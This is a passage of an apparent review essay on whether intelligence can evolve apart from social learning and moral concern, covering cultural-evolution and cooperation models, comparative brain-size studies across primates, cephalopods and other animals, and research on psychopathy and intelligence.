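- Copying must be very accurate. If social learning is already common, the fraction of a teacher's knowledge that gets through must exceed about 85%. If everyone starts as a lone learner, it must be nearly 100%.
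- The ancestors must have been fairly good at learning alone, or there would be nothing to accumulate. If they were too good at it, copying would never catch on.
- The environment must reward knowledge well enough to feed a large brain.
- The best-informed individuals must have slightly more offspring than the rest, but only slightly. If they have far more, selection favours whatever fills a brain fastest. In a population that knows little, that is learning alone, and the variation that social learning could have spread from disappears. Many such populations died out.

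Once these conditions are in place, more knowledge favours larger brains and better copying, which let the population keep still more knowledge. How often each regime appears in the simulation doesn't show how common it is in nature, because the counts depend on which settings the researchers tried. For example, they never tried a copying accuracy below 75%.

Theory of mind enters the model only through the accuracy of social learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues list theory of mind, imitation, teaching and tolerance of company among the abilities that let knowledge pass intact from one animal to another. Copying someone who is cracking a nut, for example, is easier if one can tell which of her movements are intentional. But they set the accuracy by hand and hold it fixed during each run. They suspect that evolution would increase it, which is plausible, but the model doesn't show theory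 of mind evolving. The model also has no variable for moral concern, and it seems to need none, since people can learn a skill from someone they despise.

### Why it is hard to catch up alone

Inherited knowledge can let a group know far more than one generation could discover. Suppose each generation in a band of foragers discovers 10 useful techniques and passes on 90% of what it knows. The first generation knows 10. The second inherits 9 and discovers 10 more, which makes 19, and the third reaches about 27. Growth slows because the band loses more techniques as its total rises. At 100 techniques, it would lose 10 per generation and discover 10, so the total would stop changing.

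In general, if each generation keeps a fraction $f$ of the knowledge it inherits and adds an amount $a$, then

$$K_{t+1} = fK_t + a,$$

and knowledge settles where $K = fK + a$, which gives

$$K = \frac{a}{1-f}.$$

A solitary learner inherits nothing, so $f = 0$ and it reaches only $a$ techniques. With $f = 0.9$, the band reaches ten times as many, although its members are no more inventive than the solitary learner. Most of the benefit comes as $f$ approaches 1. The band would settle at 20 techniques with $f = 0.5$ and at 1,000 with $f = 0.99$. This helps to explain why cumulative culture needs such accurate copying in the simulation, where the fraction of a teacher's knowledge that learners acquire plays roughly the role of $f$.

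The formula allows a solitary animal to know 100 techniques, but the animal would have to discover ten times as much in its own lifetime, perhaps by living much longer or learning much faster. Such an animal would be hard for natural selection to produce. In the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, a lone learner can discover more if it has a larger brain, but the burden of that brain rises faster than its size. A lone learner also has to leave part of its brain unfilled, and unfilled brain is as much of a burden as filled brain. A rich habitat can offset some of this burden. High intelligence without social learning should therefore be rare but not impossible, and more likely where food is plentiful for an animal that can work out how to get it.

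Knowledge also differs from general intelligence. A forager who has memorized 100 techniques might be no better at an unfamiliar problem than one who has memorized ten. Muthukrishna and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a larger brain is always better at learning alone, even if it evolved because copying others was useful. If so, a species could become good at solving new problems partly as a side effect of being good at copying old solutions. But an animal might instead evolve a large memory with little ingenuity.

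The advantage comes from keeping knowledge, which animals usually do by living with others. A computer program that saves everything it learns has $f = 1$, so its knowledge grows by $a$ every round without levelling off, whether or not anyone else exists.

Other models of social learning give different results under different assumptions. In *The importance of life history and population regulation*, Deffner and McElreath (2020) found that longer lives favoured individual learning over copying, although long-lived primates seem to rely more on copying. In their simulation, only the young learn. They either copy a random adult or try to work out the right behaviour alone, which lowers their chance of surviving to adulthood. Occasionally the environment changes and makes everyone's behaviour obsolete. When lives are long, many adults learned before the last change, so copying them is less likely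 to work. A long life also gives an animal more time to make up for the risk of having learned alone. When Deffner and McElreath cut the reduction in survival from learning alone from 5% to 1%, the effect largely vanished. They conclude that explaining the real association between long lives and social learning will take models with cumulative culture and more selective learners.

### Food, cooperation and competition

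Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation predicts how brain size should vary with other traits, but it measures brains in arbitrary units. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, wanted a model that would predict brain size as a weight. They divided the body of a simulated female into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, and used measured energy requirements for each where they could. Genes determine how much energy goes into growing each tissue at each age. The brain uses part of its energy to acquire and remember skills, which help the female get more energy.

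In the model, a female can face four kinds of challenge: foraging alone (ecological), foraging with a partner (cooperative), trying to outwit another individual (between individuals), and joining a partner to try to outwit another pair (between groups). Brains and bodies of modern human size evolved when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative, 10% were between groups and none were between individuals.

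These figures are the proportions of challenges that a simulated female meets, so they don't mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth of the human brain. In the simulation, ecological challenges drive the growth, while cooperation makes brains *smaller* because an individual with a capable partner can rely on the partner's skills and needs less skill of her own. Competition between individuals doesn't drive the growth either. *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture*, a short essay on the model, explains that competition sets off an arms race in which winning takes such a large brain that reproducing early becomes the better strategy.

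*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the modellers found these percentages by searching for the mixture that came closest to observed adult brain and body sizes. They didn't measure how early humans spent their time. The best fit for Neanderthals was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. Few data exist on how either species divided its time, so it is hard to check whether these mixtures are realistic.

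The model produces brains and bodies about the size of a Neanderthal's even when every challenge is ecological, so that nobody cooperates or competes over food. But this happens only if learning has weakly diminishing returns, meaning that someone who is already skilled can keep gaining a lot from learning more. A solitary forager would probably run out of useful things to learn. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep the returns high, since a group's accumulated knowledge gives even an expert more to learn. The model doesn't include culture, so this is an interpretation of one of its settings. If it is correct, even the simulated forager who meets every challenge alone depends on knowledge gained from other people.

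Models differ on whether cooperation makes brains smaller. In Gavrilets's *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), as Muthukrishna and colleagues describe it, competition between groups selects for the ability to collaborate, and ecological pressures then reinforce it. The difference may come from the tasks brains perform in each model. Cooperation makes a large brain less worthwhile if a partner's brain can substitute for one's own, but more worthwhile if working together is itself the difficult task. Real cooperation surely involves both, since a child can eat what a skilled hunter brings home, but coordinating a hunt is hard.

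#### A brain that grows with something else

All these explanations suggest that evolution favoured larger brains for something they do. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, showed that human-sized brains can instead evolve as a side effect of selection for another trait. In much the same way, a farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk may end up with larger cows, because some of the genes that raise milk yield also raise body size.

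His version of the model adds the path that evolution takes from one generation to the next. A female's fertility depends only on her supply of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and her chance of surviving each year is constant. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. In simplified form, the change in brain size $B$ is

$$\Delta B \propto \sum_j C_j S_j,$$

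where $S_j$ is the strength of selection on follicles at age $j$, and $C_j$ measures how far the same genetic changes affect both brain size and follicles at that age. If every $C_j$ were zero, the brain would not change at all.

In the simulation, mutations that enlarge the brain tend to reduce the number of follicles early in life and raise it later. This is presumably because a girl who puts more resources into her brain has fewer left for reproduction at first but gets more food as an adult. The later gain outweighs the early loss, so average brain weight rises from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg. Difficult foraging and lasting returns from learning create this link between brains and later fertility, and without it the brain doesn't grow. In one run with the same challenges but different ancestors, the brain disappeared.

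Selection doesn't act directly on brain size in the model because of how González-Forero set up survival and fertility, so the model can't show that such selection was absent in real human evolution. For example, it would not capture an advantage that clever people had in avoiding leopards. He did show that direct selection isn't necessary, which many biologists would have doubted. The brain is still useful even though it is called a "by-product", since the simulated females need it to find food. González-Forero says he has shown only how human brain size could have evolved.

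González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with the fossil record and found an uneven fit. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* matches fairly well, but the simulated *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained human relative, reaches its final brain size much too early. On the path to the older, smaller-brained *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between about 400 g and almost 1,000 g before reaching the right figure, which is hard to believe of any real lineage.

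These models mildly support the possibility of a mind that is intelligent but unsociable. They suggest that the demands of foraging can explain much of the intelligence that the social brain hypothesis attributes to group life. They also suggest that reaching human-level intelligence requires knowledge from other people or an equivalent source. Both conclusions offer little evidence about whether those people have to be kind to each other.

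### When it pays to treat others well

Animals that depend on a group for knowledge, food or safety have a lot to lose if they are expelled for harming other members. They can learn from members they dislike, but not after they have been expelled. In the simulations Markov and Markov (2020) describe in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, brains and culture were more likely to drive each other's growth when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

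But helping the group uses an individual's own time and energy, and one that takes help without giving any should do better than one that gives. Biologists have proposed several explanations for how helping could still evolve, and each works only under certain conditions.

The best known is *reciprocity*, or helping those who help in return. Robert Trivers set out the idea in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Suppose that sharing a meal costs the giver 1 unit but is worth 3 to a hungry neighbour, and that after each meeting there is a probability $w$ that the two will meet again. If both share every time, each gains 2 per meeting. They can expect $1/(1-w)$ meetings, so each gains $2/(1-w)$ in total. A cheat who takes a meal and gives nothing gets 3 once, after which the neighbour stops sharing. Sharing is better when

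$$\frac{2}{1-w} > 3,$$

which means that $w$ must be greater than 1/3. More generally, the chance of meeting again must exceed the cost of helping divided by its benefit. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton derived a condition of this kind in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They also saw that a lone reciprocator surrounded by cheats would simply lose its first meal to each of them, so reciprocity probably has to begin among relatives or in small clusters.

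Reciprocity takes memory and some patience, but it doesn't take concern for others, since a selfish animal would also share if it could work out that sharing would benefit it later. Trivers thought that selection had produced feelings such as gratitude, guilt and sympathy to regulate these exchanges, which makes sense for animals that can't work this out. But a mind that could would also know when it was meeting someone for the last time, and would then have no selfish reason to share.

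Cooperation can also evolve through *partner choice*, in which individuals leave bad partners for better ones. *Biological Markets* (Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein, 1995) compares this to a market. Suppose two hunters each earn 4 units per hunt, and the fair one gives 1 to his companions while the mean one keeps all 4. If the fair hunter gets invited on five hunts a month and the mean one on only two, the fair hunter ends up with 15 units and the mean one with 8. This works only if the companions can tell the two hunters apart and have somebody else to hunt with. Otherwise, both hunters go on the same number of hunts and the mean one ends up with more.

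Partner choice seems to me the likeliest of these mechanisms to favour moral concern as such, as opposed to good behaviour.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that honest feelings can benefit the people who have them because they are hard to fake. Someone who blushes when he lies is a poor liar, but others will trust him with their money for that reason. If companions can judge character from faces, voices and years of small favours, being trustworthy may be the easiest way to look trustworthy. This holds only if trustworthiness is hard to fake. A very good actor could gain the same social benefits without caring about others, and acting that well requires a good theory of mind.

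The remaining mechanism is *punishment*. If a cheat saves 1 unit and has a 20% chance of getting caught, a penalty of more than 5 units makes cheating a loss on average. But punishing also has a downside for the punisher, if only the risk of a fight. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore do slightly better than punishers, who may die out. Punishment can last if it takes little effort or risk, if punishers gain a reputation from it, or if people also punish those who fail to punish.

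Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the last possibility in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They found that such punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, even behaviour that helps nobody. A group could use it to make members share food or wear a particular hat. Darwin's hive-bees, with their sacred duty to kill their brothers, would fit this model. Punishment gives individuals a strong reason to learn what their neighbours will condemn, which is moral knowledge, but a much weaker reason to care whether the neighbours are right.

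### Why a few cheats persist

Even where cooperation is beneficial, some cheats can persist. Suppose cooperating reduces each individual's fitness by $c$. Cheats avoid this loss but suffer a penalty that grows as they become more common. For example, people leave their doors unlocked and lend money to strangers when cheats are rare, but buy locks and share information as cheats multiply, which makes cheating harder. Let the penalty be $kx$, where $x$ is the fraction of cheats in the population.

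Cheating pays as long as $kx$ is less than $c$, so cheats become more common. Once $kx$ is greater than $c$, they become less common. They settle where the two are equal:

$$kx = c, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{c}{k}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $k = 25$, cheats settle at 4% of the population. At 2%, their penalty would be only 0.5, less than the 1 they save by not cooperating, so their numbers would grow. At 10%, it would be 2.5, and their numbers would fall. If people became twice as vigilant, so that $k = 50$, cheats would settle at 2%. They would never disappear, because people look for them less as they become rarer.

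The 4% follows from numbers chosen for the example, so it isn't an estimate of how common any real kind of person is. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some psychopaths persist for this sort of reason, but settling that question requires clinical and genetic evidence. The equation also can't distinguish a population in which 4% of individuals always cheat from one in which everybody cheats 4% of the time, although only the first contains a distinct kind of mind.

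The result depends heavily on the assumption that the penalty rises as cheats spread. It could just as well fall, because fewer honest people would be left to punish them. Suppose the penalty is $25(1-x)$, proportional to the share of honest people. Cheats then die out if they make up less than 96% of the population and take over completely if they make up more. The same parameter values now give two possible outcomes, neither of which is a small, stable minority of cheats.

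All these models of cooperation assume that offspring tend to inherit their parents' strategy, through genes or upbringing, and that strategies with higher payoffs spread. They also assume the payoffs rather than measure them. Trivers showed that reciprocity can spread if the same animals keep meeting, but field biologists have to find out whether they do. The equations include only what individuals do, so a cooperator would leave the same number of descendants whether it acted from love, habit or fear of its neighbours.

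These models also assume that individuals need each other and are about equally vulnerable. In the cheating example, $k$ measures how much a wary population can harm a cheat. It is much lower for a cheat strong enough to ignore its neighbours, or one that needs nothing they could withhold. If $k$ falls below $c$, the penalty is always smaller than the saving, so cheating is advantageous however many others cheat.

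## Comparisons of brains and social life across animal species

A simulation can show that a solitary animal could evolve a large brain. To find out whether any has, biologists compare living species, from monkeys that live in troops to octopuses that meet mainly to mate.

Much of this work tests the social brain hypothesis, which ties large brains to group living. The primatologist Alison Jolly noticed that the lemurs she watched in Madagascar had busy social lives but were poor at handling unfamiliar objects. In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), she suggested that social life came first in primates and intelligence followed. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), Nicholas Humphrey argued that finding food is too easy to explain the intelligence apes show in laboratories. He thought dealing with companions was harder because, as in chess, the other player keeps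 changing the position. In 1992, Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had a larger *neocortex*, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, relative to the rest of the brain. Extending this relationship to humans gave a natural group size of about 150 people, now known as Dunbar's number.

The social brain hypothesis at first emphasised competition and deception, but Dunbar and Susanne Shultz later stressed recognising individuals, calming conflicts and holding the group together (Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues, 2018, *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*). Both versions predict larger brains in social species, but the earlier one would favour animals that are good at outwitting others, while the later one would favour animals that get along with their group.

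### Why related species are not independent evidence

A typical test starts with a list of species and an equation such as

$$\log(\text{brain}) = a + b\log(\text{body}) + c\,(\text{group size}) + d\,(\text{diet}) + \text{error}.$$

Researchers have to include body weight because large animals have large brains. In the primate data that Grabowski and colleagues analysed, $b$ is about 0.56, so a species ten times as heavy as another has a brain about 3.6 times as large. Body weight alone explains about 80% of the variation. The social brain hypothesis concerns the remaining variation and predicts that $c$ is positive. A link with diet would suggest either that finding fruit takes a good memory or that rich food supplies the energy for a brain that evolved for some other reason. Many researchers also include life history, such as lifespan and age at weaning, because large brains take a long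 time to grow.

The simplest way to estimate $c$ is to treat each species as a separate piece of evidence, but this can be badly misleading. One analysis of carnivores found that species with large brains for their size were more often social. According to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012), Finarelli and Flynn showed in 2009 that this trend disappeared once they left out the dog family. Wolves and jackals may have inherited both their large brains and their sociability from a common ancestor. If so, the two traits came together only once, possibly by coincidence, and thirty descendants with both traits should not count as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

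A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the errors for every pair of $n$ species have a correlation of $r$, those species provide as much information about their family's average as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

unrelated ones. With 30 species and a correlation of 0.9, that is 30/27.1, or about 1.1 species.

*Phylogenetic regression* corrects for shared ancestry with a dated family tree. In a common version, the expected correlation between two species' errors is $\lambda s$, where $s$ is the share of the tree's history that they spent as a single lineage. The primate tree that Grabowski and colleagues used goes back 73 million years. Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 7 million years ago, so they were a single lineage for about 66 million of those years, and their $s$ is about 0.9. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ from the data. A value of 0 means close relatives are no more alike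 than distant ones, and 1 means they are as alike as random drift along the branches would make them. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) reports a $\lambda$ of 0.87 for relative brain size across 1,886 bird species, so ignoring ancestry in birds would be a serious mistake.

The correction's reliability depends on its assumptions about evolution. Grabowski and colleagues object that the standard version treats adaptation as instantaneous. It counts a monkey whose ancestors began living in groups recently the same as one whose ancestors did so 30 million years ago, although the first monkey's brain has had much less time to change. Their method estimates the speed of adaptation and accounts for how long each lineage has had each way of life.

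### The dispute over primates

Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham challenged the social brain hypothesis in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They used data on 144 primate species, more than three times as many as most earlier tests, and accounted for how closely the species are related. They suggested that fruit-eaters need larger brains because they have to remember where food is and often have to extract it.

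Grabowski and colleagues collected brain and body sizes for 183 species, 128 of which had the complete records on diet and social life that their main analysis needed. They found that both diet and social life helped explain differences in brain size. Their best model used whether a species specialises in eating leaves, its mating system and its group size. Together these explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body size (their results table gives 35%). Since body size had already explained about 80% of the variation, the three factors added only 6–7% of the total.

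The social effect came from mating systems. In some primates, females live scattered and a male's range overlaps several of theirs, while in others several males and females live and mate in one group. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that a lineage that spent all 73 million years in mixed groups would end up with three times the relative brain size of a lineage whose females lived scattered throughout. Brains were 2.7% smaller for each doubling of group size, apparently because of lemurs and their relatives. A switch to eating leaves cut the projected brain size by almost half, but the standard error was nearly as large as the effect. Grabowski and colleagues think that leaf-eaters may have lost brain tissue because they need a large gut, which uses a lot of energy. If so, a fruit diet could be associated with large brains without being much of an intellectual challenge.

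*Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) showed how easily such disagreements can be produced, using data on 40 primate species. It tested all 63 possible combinations of six common predictors, including female group size, fruit in the diet and lifespan, first for the whole brain and then for the neocortex. Each predictor appeared in 32 combinations. Fruit was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in 26 of them but never of neocortex size. Female group size was significant for the whole brain in only 4 but for the neocortex in all 32. Whether a researcher favoured diet or social life would therefore depend on which brain measure they chose.

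Wartel and colleagues also reversed both of DeCasien's main results. The effect of fruit was no longer statistically significant when they added dietary and other data from other sources, and group size became significant when they used different brain measurements. Dunbar's number fell from 150 to 22 with more data and a correction for ancestry. The new estimate had a 95% prediction interval from one millionth of a person to about 310 million people, so neither number reliably predicts human group size.

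Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, and they think there is a pattern in the conflicting results. Social measures correlated with the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain in all 6 analyses that tested it, but with relative brain size in only 7 of 15. Leaf-eating correlated with smaller relative brain size in 6 of 7. They argue that absolute brain size and neocortex measures reflect how much information an animal can process, while relative brain size mostly reflects whether it has the resources to grow a large brain for its body. They also think the diet data DeCasien used are unreliable.

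This is a reasonable explanation, and the results of Wartel and colleagues fit it well. But many of the 44 analyses reuse data from the same brains, and Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge that researchers may have left null results unpublished. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) also reports nearly the opposite in 83 primates. Whole-brain size, corrected for body weight, was associated with a varied diet and larger groups, while the best model for the neocortex included diet and home range but no social measure. The paper compared the neocortex with the rest of the brain instead of with the body, which may account for the difference.

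The primate evidence therefore suggests that both food and social life mattered for brain size, without establishing which mattered more. It also doesn't show that social life caused brains to grow, since large brains might instead have allowed primates to live in complicated groups. Shultz and Dunbar reply that stable groups appeared early in primate history, when primates became active by day, whereas tool use and skilled food extraction came later and in few lineages. Even if that order is right, it doesn't show that living in groups made brains grow.

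### Testing intelligence directly

Brain size is a rough measure of intelligence. Crows and parrots, for example, have small brains that hold a great many neurons because the neurons are densely packed. Behavioural tests would be better evidence, but Shultz and Dunbar note that researchers have tested fewer than two dozen of the 250 or so primate species on the standard measures.

A recent meta-analysis by Speechley and colleagues pooled research on sociality and cognition across many animals. According to Basava and colleagues, it found a positive link between the two in comparisons between species, in comparisons within species and in studies of individual development. The link was not significantly weaker outside the primates or when researchers measured cognition differently. However, most of the data came from mammals and birds, and insects were the only invertebrates. *Does the Post‐Natal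 Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* (2025) describes the same bias in the field as a whole. The hypothesis linking sociality to cognition began with primates and has mostly been tested on animals rather like them, so the average result is weak evidence on whether intelligence requires social life.

Comparisons within one species largely avoid the problem of ancestry. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. Living in a larger group could improve a young bird's cognition by giving it more to keep track of. But that would be a developmental effect, which could occur even if the species had evolved its brain for finding grubs.

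### Octopuses and their relatives

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Their large brains evolved separately from ours, which makes them especially useful evidence. For animals that learn alone, the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues predicts larger brains in richer habitats. It also predicts little difference in brain size between social and solitary species, or even smaller brains in the social ones.

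Basava and colleagues preregistered these predictions, then searched 3,933 papers for data on the 79 cephalopod species with comparable measurements of adult brains. They scored brain size on a logarithmic scale in standard deviations and corrected for body size and ancestry:

| Comparison | Estimated difference in brain size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor species against open-water species | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
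| Each standard deviation of minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Schooling species against solitary species | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live on the seafloor or in shallower water tended to have larger brains. Schooling species did not, although the interval for schooling includes a small positive effect. The schooling estimate was similar among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species alone (−0.24), so it was not due only to the octopuses, which are solitary and have large brains.

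The support for the model is weaker than preregistration might suggest, partly because a prediction of a weak, absent or negative effect is hard to get wrong. Basava and colleagues collected 115 variables, but only habitat, depth and sociality had complete data. They did not measure how many calories each habitat offers, and instead assumed that shallow seafloors are richer and more complex than open water, which is generally true. They also point out that large brains may have let some species move into difficult habitats, rather than the habitats having favoured large brains. The 79 species are about a tenth of living cephalopods, and most are represented by a single measured brain.

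Squid schools are also not very comparable to baboon troops, because there is little sign that squid form alliances or keep track of one another's friends. The study is therefore a weak test of whether a *complex* society would enlarge a cephalopod's brain, but it is better evidence that large brains can evolve without such a society.

#### What an octopus can do

According to Carls-Diamante's *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022), an octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of a dog. Octopuses can use tools, solve problems, find their way around and learn by sight and touch. Some play, which is rare outside mammals and birds. Octopuses and other cephalopods also adjust their camouflage and defences to the predator they face. *Cephalopod Behavior* (Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, 2022) adds that individuals differ consistently in temperament, with some much bolder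 than others, and that cephalopods have remarkably few fixed routines.

Ponte and colleagues also warn that observers tend to read human thoughts into such behaviour. Aristotle called the octopus stupid, while Darwin thought one he met in Cape Verde was watching him as closely as he was watching it. Cuttlefish courtship can be misread in the same way. A male mourning cuttlefish can show a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body and imitate a female on the other, where a rival can see it. He need not be lying, or have any idea what the rival believes. He may have evolved or learned to use the display simply because it keeps other males away.

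The octopus's nervous system is also organised differently from a dog's. About 350 million of its 500 million neurons are in the arms and only 45–50 million in the central brain, with most of the rest in the lobes that process vision. The central brain chooses an action, but neurons in the arms control most of the details. When experimenters stimulated the brain's highest movement centres, they could not make one particular arm move by itself. A severed arm will flinch from a needle, and its suckers can grip for up to three hours. Much of the octopus's neural capacity therefore goes into controlling a boneless body that can bend anywhere, so we should not expect 500 million neurons to provide as much general intelligence as they would in a dog.

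Octopuses also have little time to learn. A common octopus lives for a year or two, and most cephalopods breed once and die. They give their young little or no care after hatching, so what an octopus learns, such as how to open clams, is not passed on to its young. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, with almost no data on the others.

### Mole-rats, lizards and other awkward cases

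African mole-rats come close to a natural experiment because they all live underground and eat roots and tubers, but their social lives differ. Some species are solitary, while others live in colonies where one pair usually breeds and the offspring stay to dig, fetch food and look after the pups. Kverková and colleagues examined 11 species and found that the solitary ones had significantly more neurons in the forebrain. The number of neurons in the cortex fell as group size rose, even when the researchers excluded the naked mole-rat, which has an unusually small brain.

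Solitary mole-rats tended to have heavier brains than social mole-rats, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the solitary species also have larger bodies. Relative to body size, their brains were no larger. This suggests that a lifetime in a close-knit colony did not require a bigger brain. People sometimes cite the result as showing that solitary mole-rats have larger brains, which is only loosely true.

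Kverková and colleagues' explanation draws on the two versions of the hypothesis. A mole-rat that outwits its siblings harms its own relatives, so selection should discourage scheming. If group living enlarges brains mainly through rivalry, living in a harmonious family would not enlarge them. Colony members may even manage with less brain because they can rely on one another, much as cooperation shrank brains in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Biologists have proposed something similar for ants, whose workers specialise in particular tasks, but *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Among some ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains.

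There is also some evidence from birds that rivalry matters. Hardie and Cooney found that highly social birds did not have larger brains than solitary ones, while species that defend a territory all year had larger brains than those that defend none. However, they counted a species as highly social if partners stayed together for years, even if each pair lived apart from other birds. Each social measure also explained less than 1% of the variation in brain size.

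According to Basava and colleagues, *Brain size, ecology and sociality* (De Meester, Huyghe and Van Damme, 2019) found that solitary reptile species had larger relative brains than social ones. The study also found no link between brain size and habitat complexity, so its results fit poorly with both the simplest ecological explanation and the social one. Anole Annals' *Do anoles have the largest brains of all squamates* (2019) used the same data and found that the Puerto Rican spotted anole, a small tree lizard, had the largest brain for its body of any lizard or snake. A large monitor lizard has a far larger brain in absolute terms, so the choice of measure can determine which animal looks more intelligent even when neither has been tested.

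Bears and many members of the weasel family are also largely solitary and have relatively large brains. But their young spend months or years with their mothers, as do those of orangutans, the least sociable of the great apes, so an adult that lives alone may still owe much of its skill to its mother. Octopuses grow up without parents, so they are the best evidence that considerable intelligence can evolve with hardly any social life.

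### What solitary animals have not done

No known solitary species has anything like science, or a technology that improves from one generation to the next. This doesn't settle how far intelligence can develop without social life, because only one lineage has built such a technology. Humanity is therefore a single data point, by the same reasoning that counted thirty dogs as about one. Humans also differ from octopuses in having long lives, a skeleton and access to fire, any of which might matter as much as social life.

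Social life alone is not enough for a species to develop science, since wolves and baboons have lived in groups for a very long time without inventing much. A better reason to doubt that a solitary animal could do so is that science requires accumulated knowledge, which depends on a reliable way of inheriting what others have learned. Species comparisons are consistent with this argument but can hardly confirm it, because only humans have developed science.

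The brain comparisons provide even less evidence about theory of mind and moral concern. None of them measured either capacity, and group size is a poor substitute. Squid can swim in a school without understanding one another, and a mole-rat can feed its siblings without any idea that it ought to.

Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in 68 genera of primates and looked for those that tend to appear together. Deception fell into one cluster with tool use, innovation, social learning, forming alliances and breaking up fights. Fathers' care, help with other animals' young and joint defence of a range fell into another. Genera that scored high on the first cluster had larger brains in absolute terms, while those that scored high on the second had smaller ones. This may be partly because the most devoted helpers, marmosets and tamarins, are tiny. Care for another's infant is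 probably the nearest thing to moral concern in these data, but it is not the same.

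## Human conditions in which intelligence and social or moral capacities diverge

Psychologists can test theory of mind and moral knowledge directly in humans, unlike in squid or mole-rats, and compare the results with intelligence. Most of this research has focused on three conditions. People with strong psychopathic traits show little guilt or concern for others. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what non-autistic people are thinking. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, tend to be strongly drawn to other people and to score low on intelligence tests. People within each group differ greatly, so a group average may be a poor guide to any one person.

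### Psychopathy and intelligence

Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which they score from an interview and case files. Scores run from 0 to 40, and many researchers use 30 as the cut-off. Factor 1 covers charm, manipulation, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle. Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires and treat psychopathy as a trait everybody has to some degree.

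The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy, thought the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person", according to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested this "evil genius" hypothesis and the opposite one, that people manipulate others to make up for low intelligence. They pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people to see how intelligence correlated with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate). The average correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis. However, they left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and so probably many of the people with the strongest traits.

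A newer meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, included offenders. Across 152 results from 34,253 people, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.075, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would score about one IQ point below average. The link came from the impulsive, antisocial traits of Factor 2, while grandiosity and superficial charm had no relationship with intelligence. An earlier meta-analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), also found a small negative link between psychopathy and intelligence.

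*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined raw data from seven research teams, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy, although most of the separate sets showed about −0.1. Each sample may have covered too narrow a range of scores to reveal the full relationship. But the samples came from different institutions, and the stronger correlation could also have arisen if people in a few of the samples had high psychopathy scores and, for unrelated reasons, little schooling.

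The size of the correlation affects how often high intelligence and very strong psychopathic traits should occur together. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.075 means that about 1.6% of people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3% of the whole population. With a correlation of −0.32, the figure would be about 0.3%. Such people should exist on either estimate, but on the second they would be nearly nine times rarer than if the two traits were unrelated.

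### Do people with psychopathic traits know right from wrong?

People with psychopathic traits are real examples of what philosophers call an amoralist only if they know right from wrong and don't care. One test of this knowledge is whether people can separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think hitting a waiter would be wrong whatever the restaurant's rules, but wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only because of custom. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders drew this distinction poorly. He suggested that children normally find other people's distress upsetting, and that this is how they learn that harm is wrong.

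In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts and asked them to identify the moral wrongs. They told the offenders that exactly half the acts were moral wrongs, to discourage them from calling everything seriously wrong. Offenders hoping for parole might do that even if they could tell the acts apart. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list, but IQ did.

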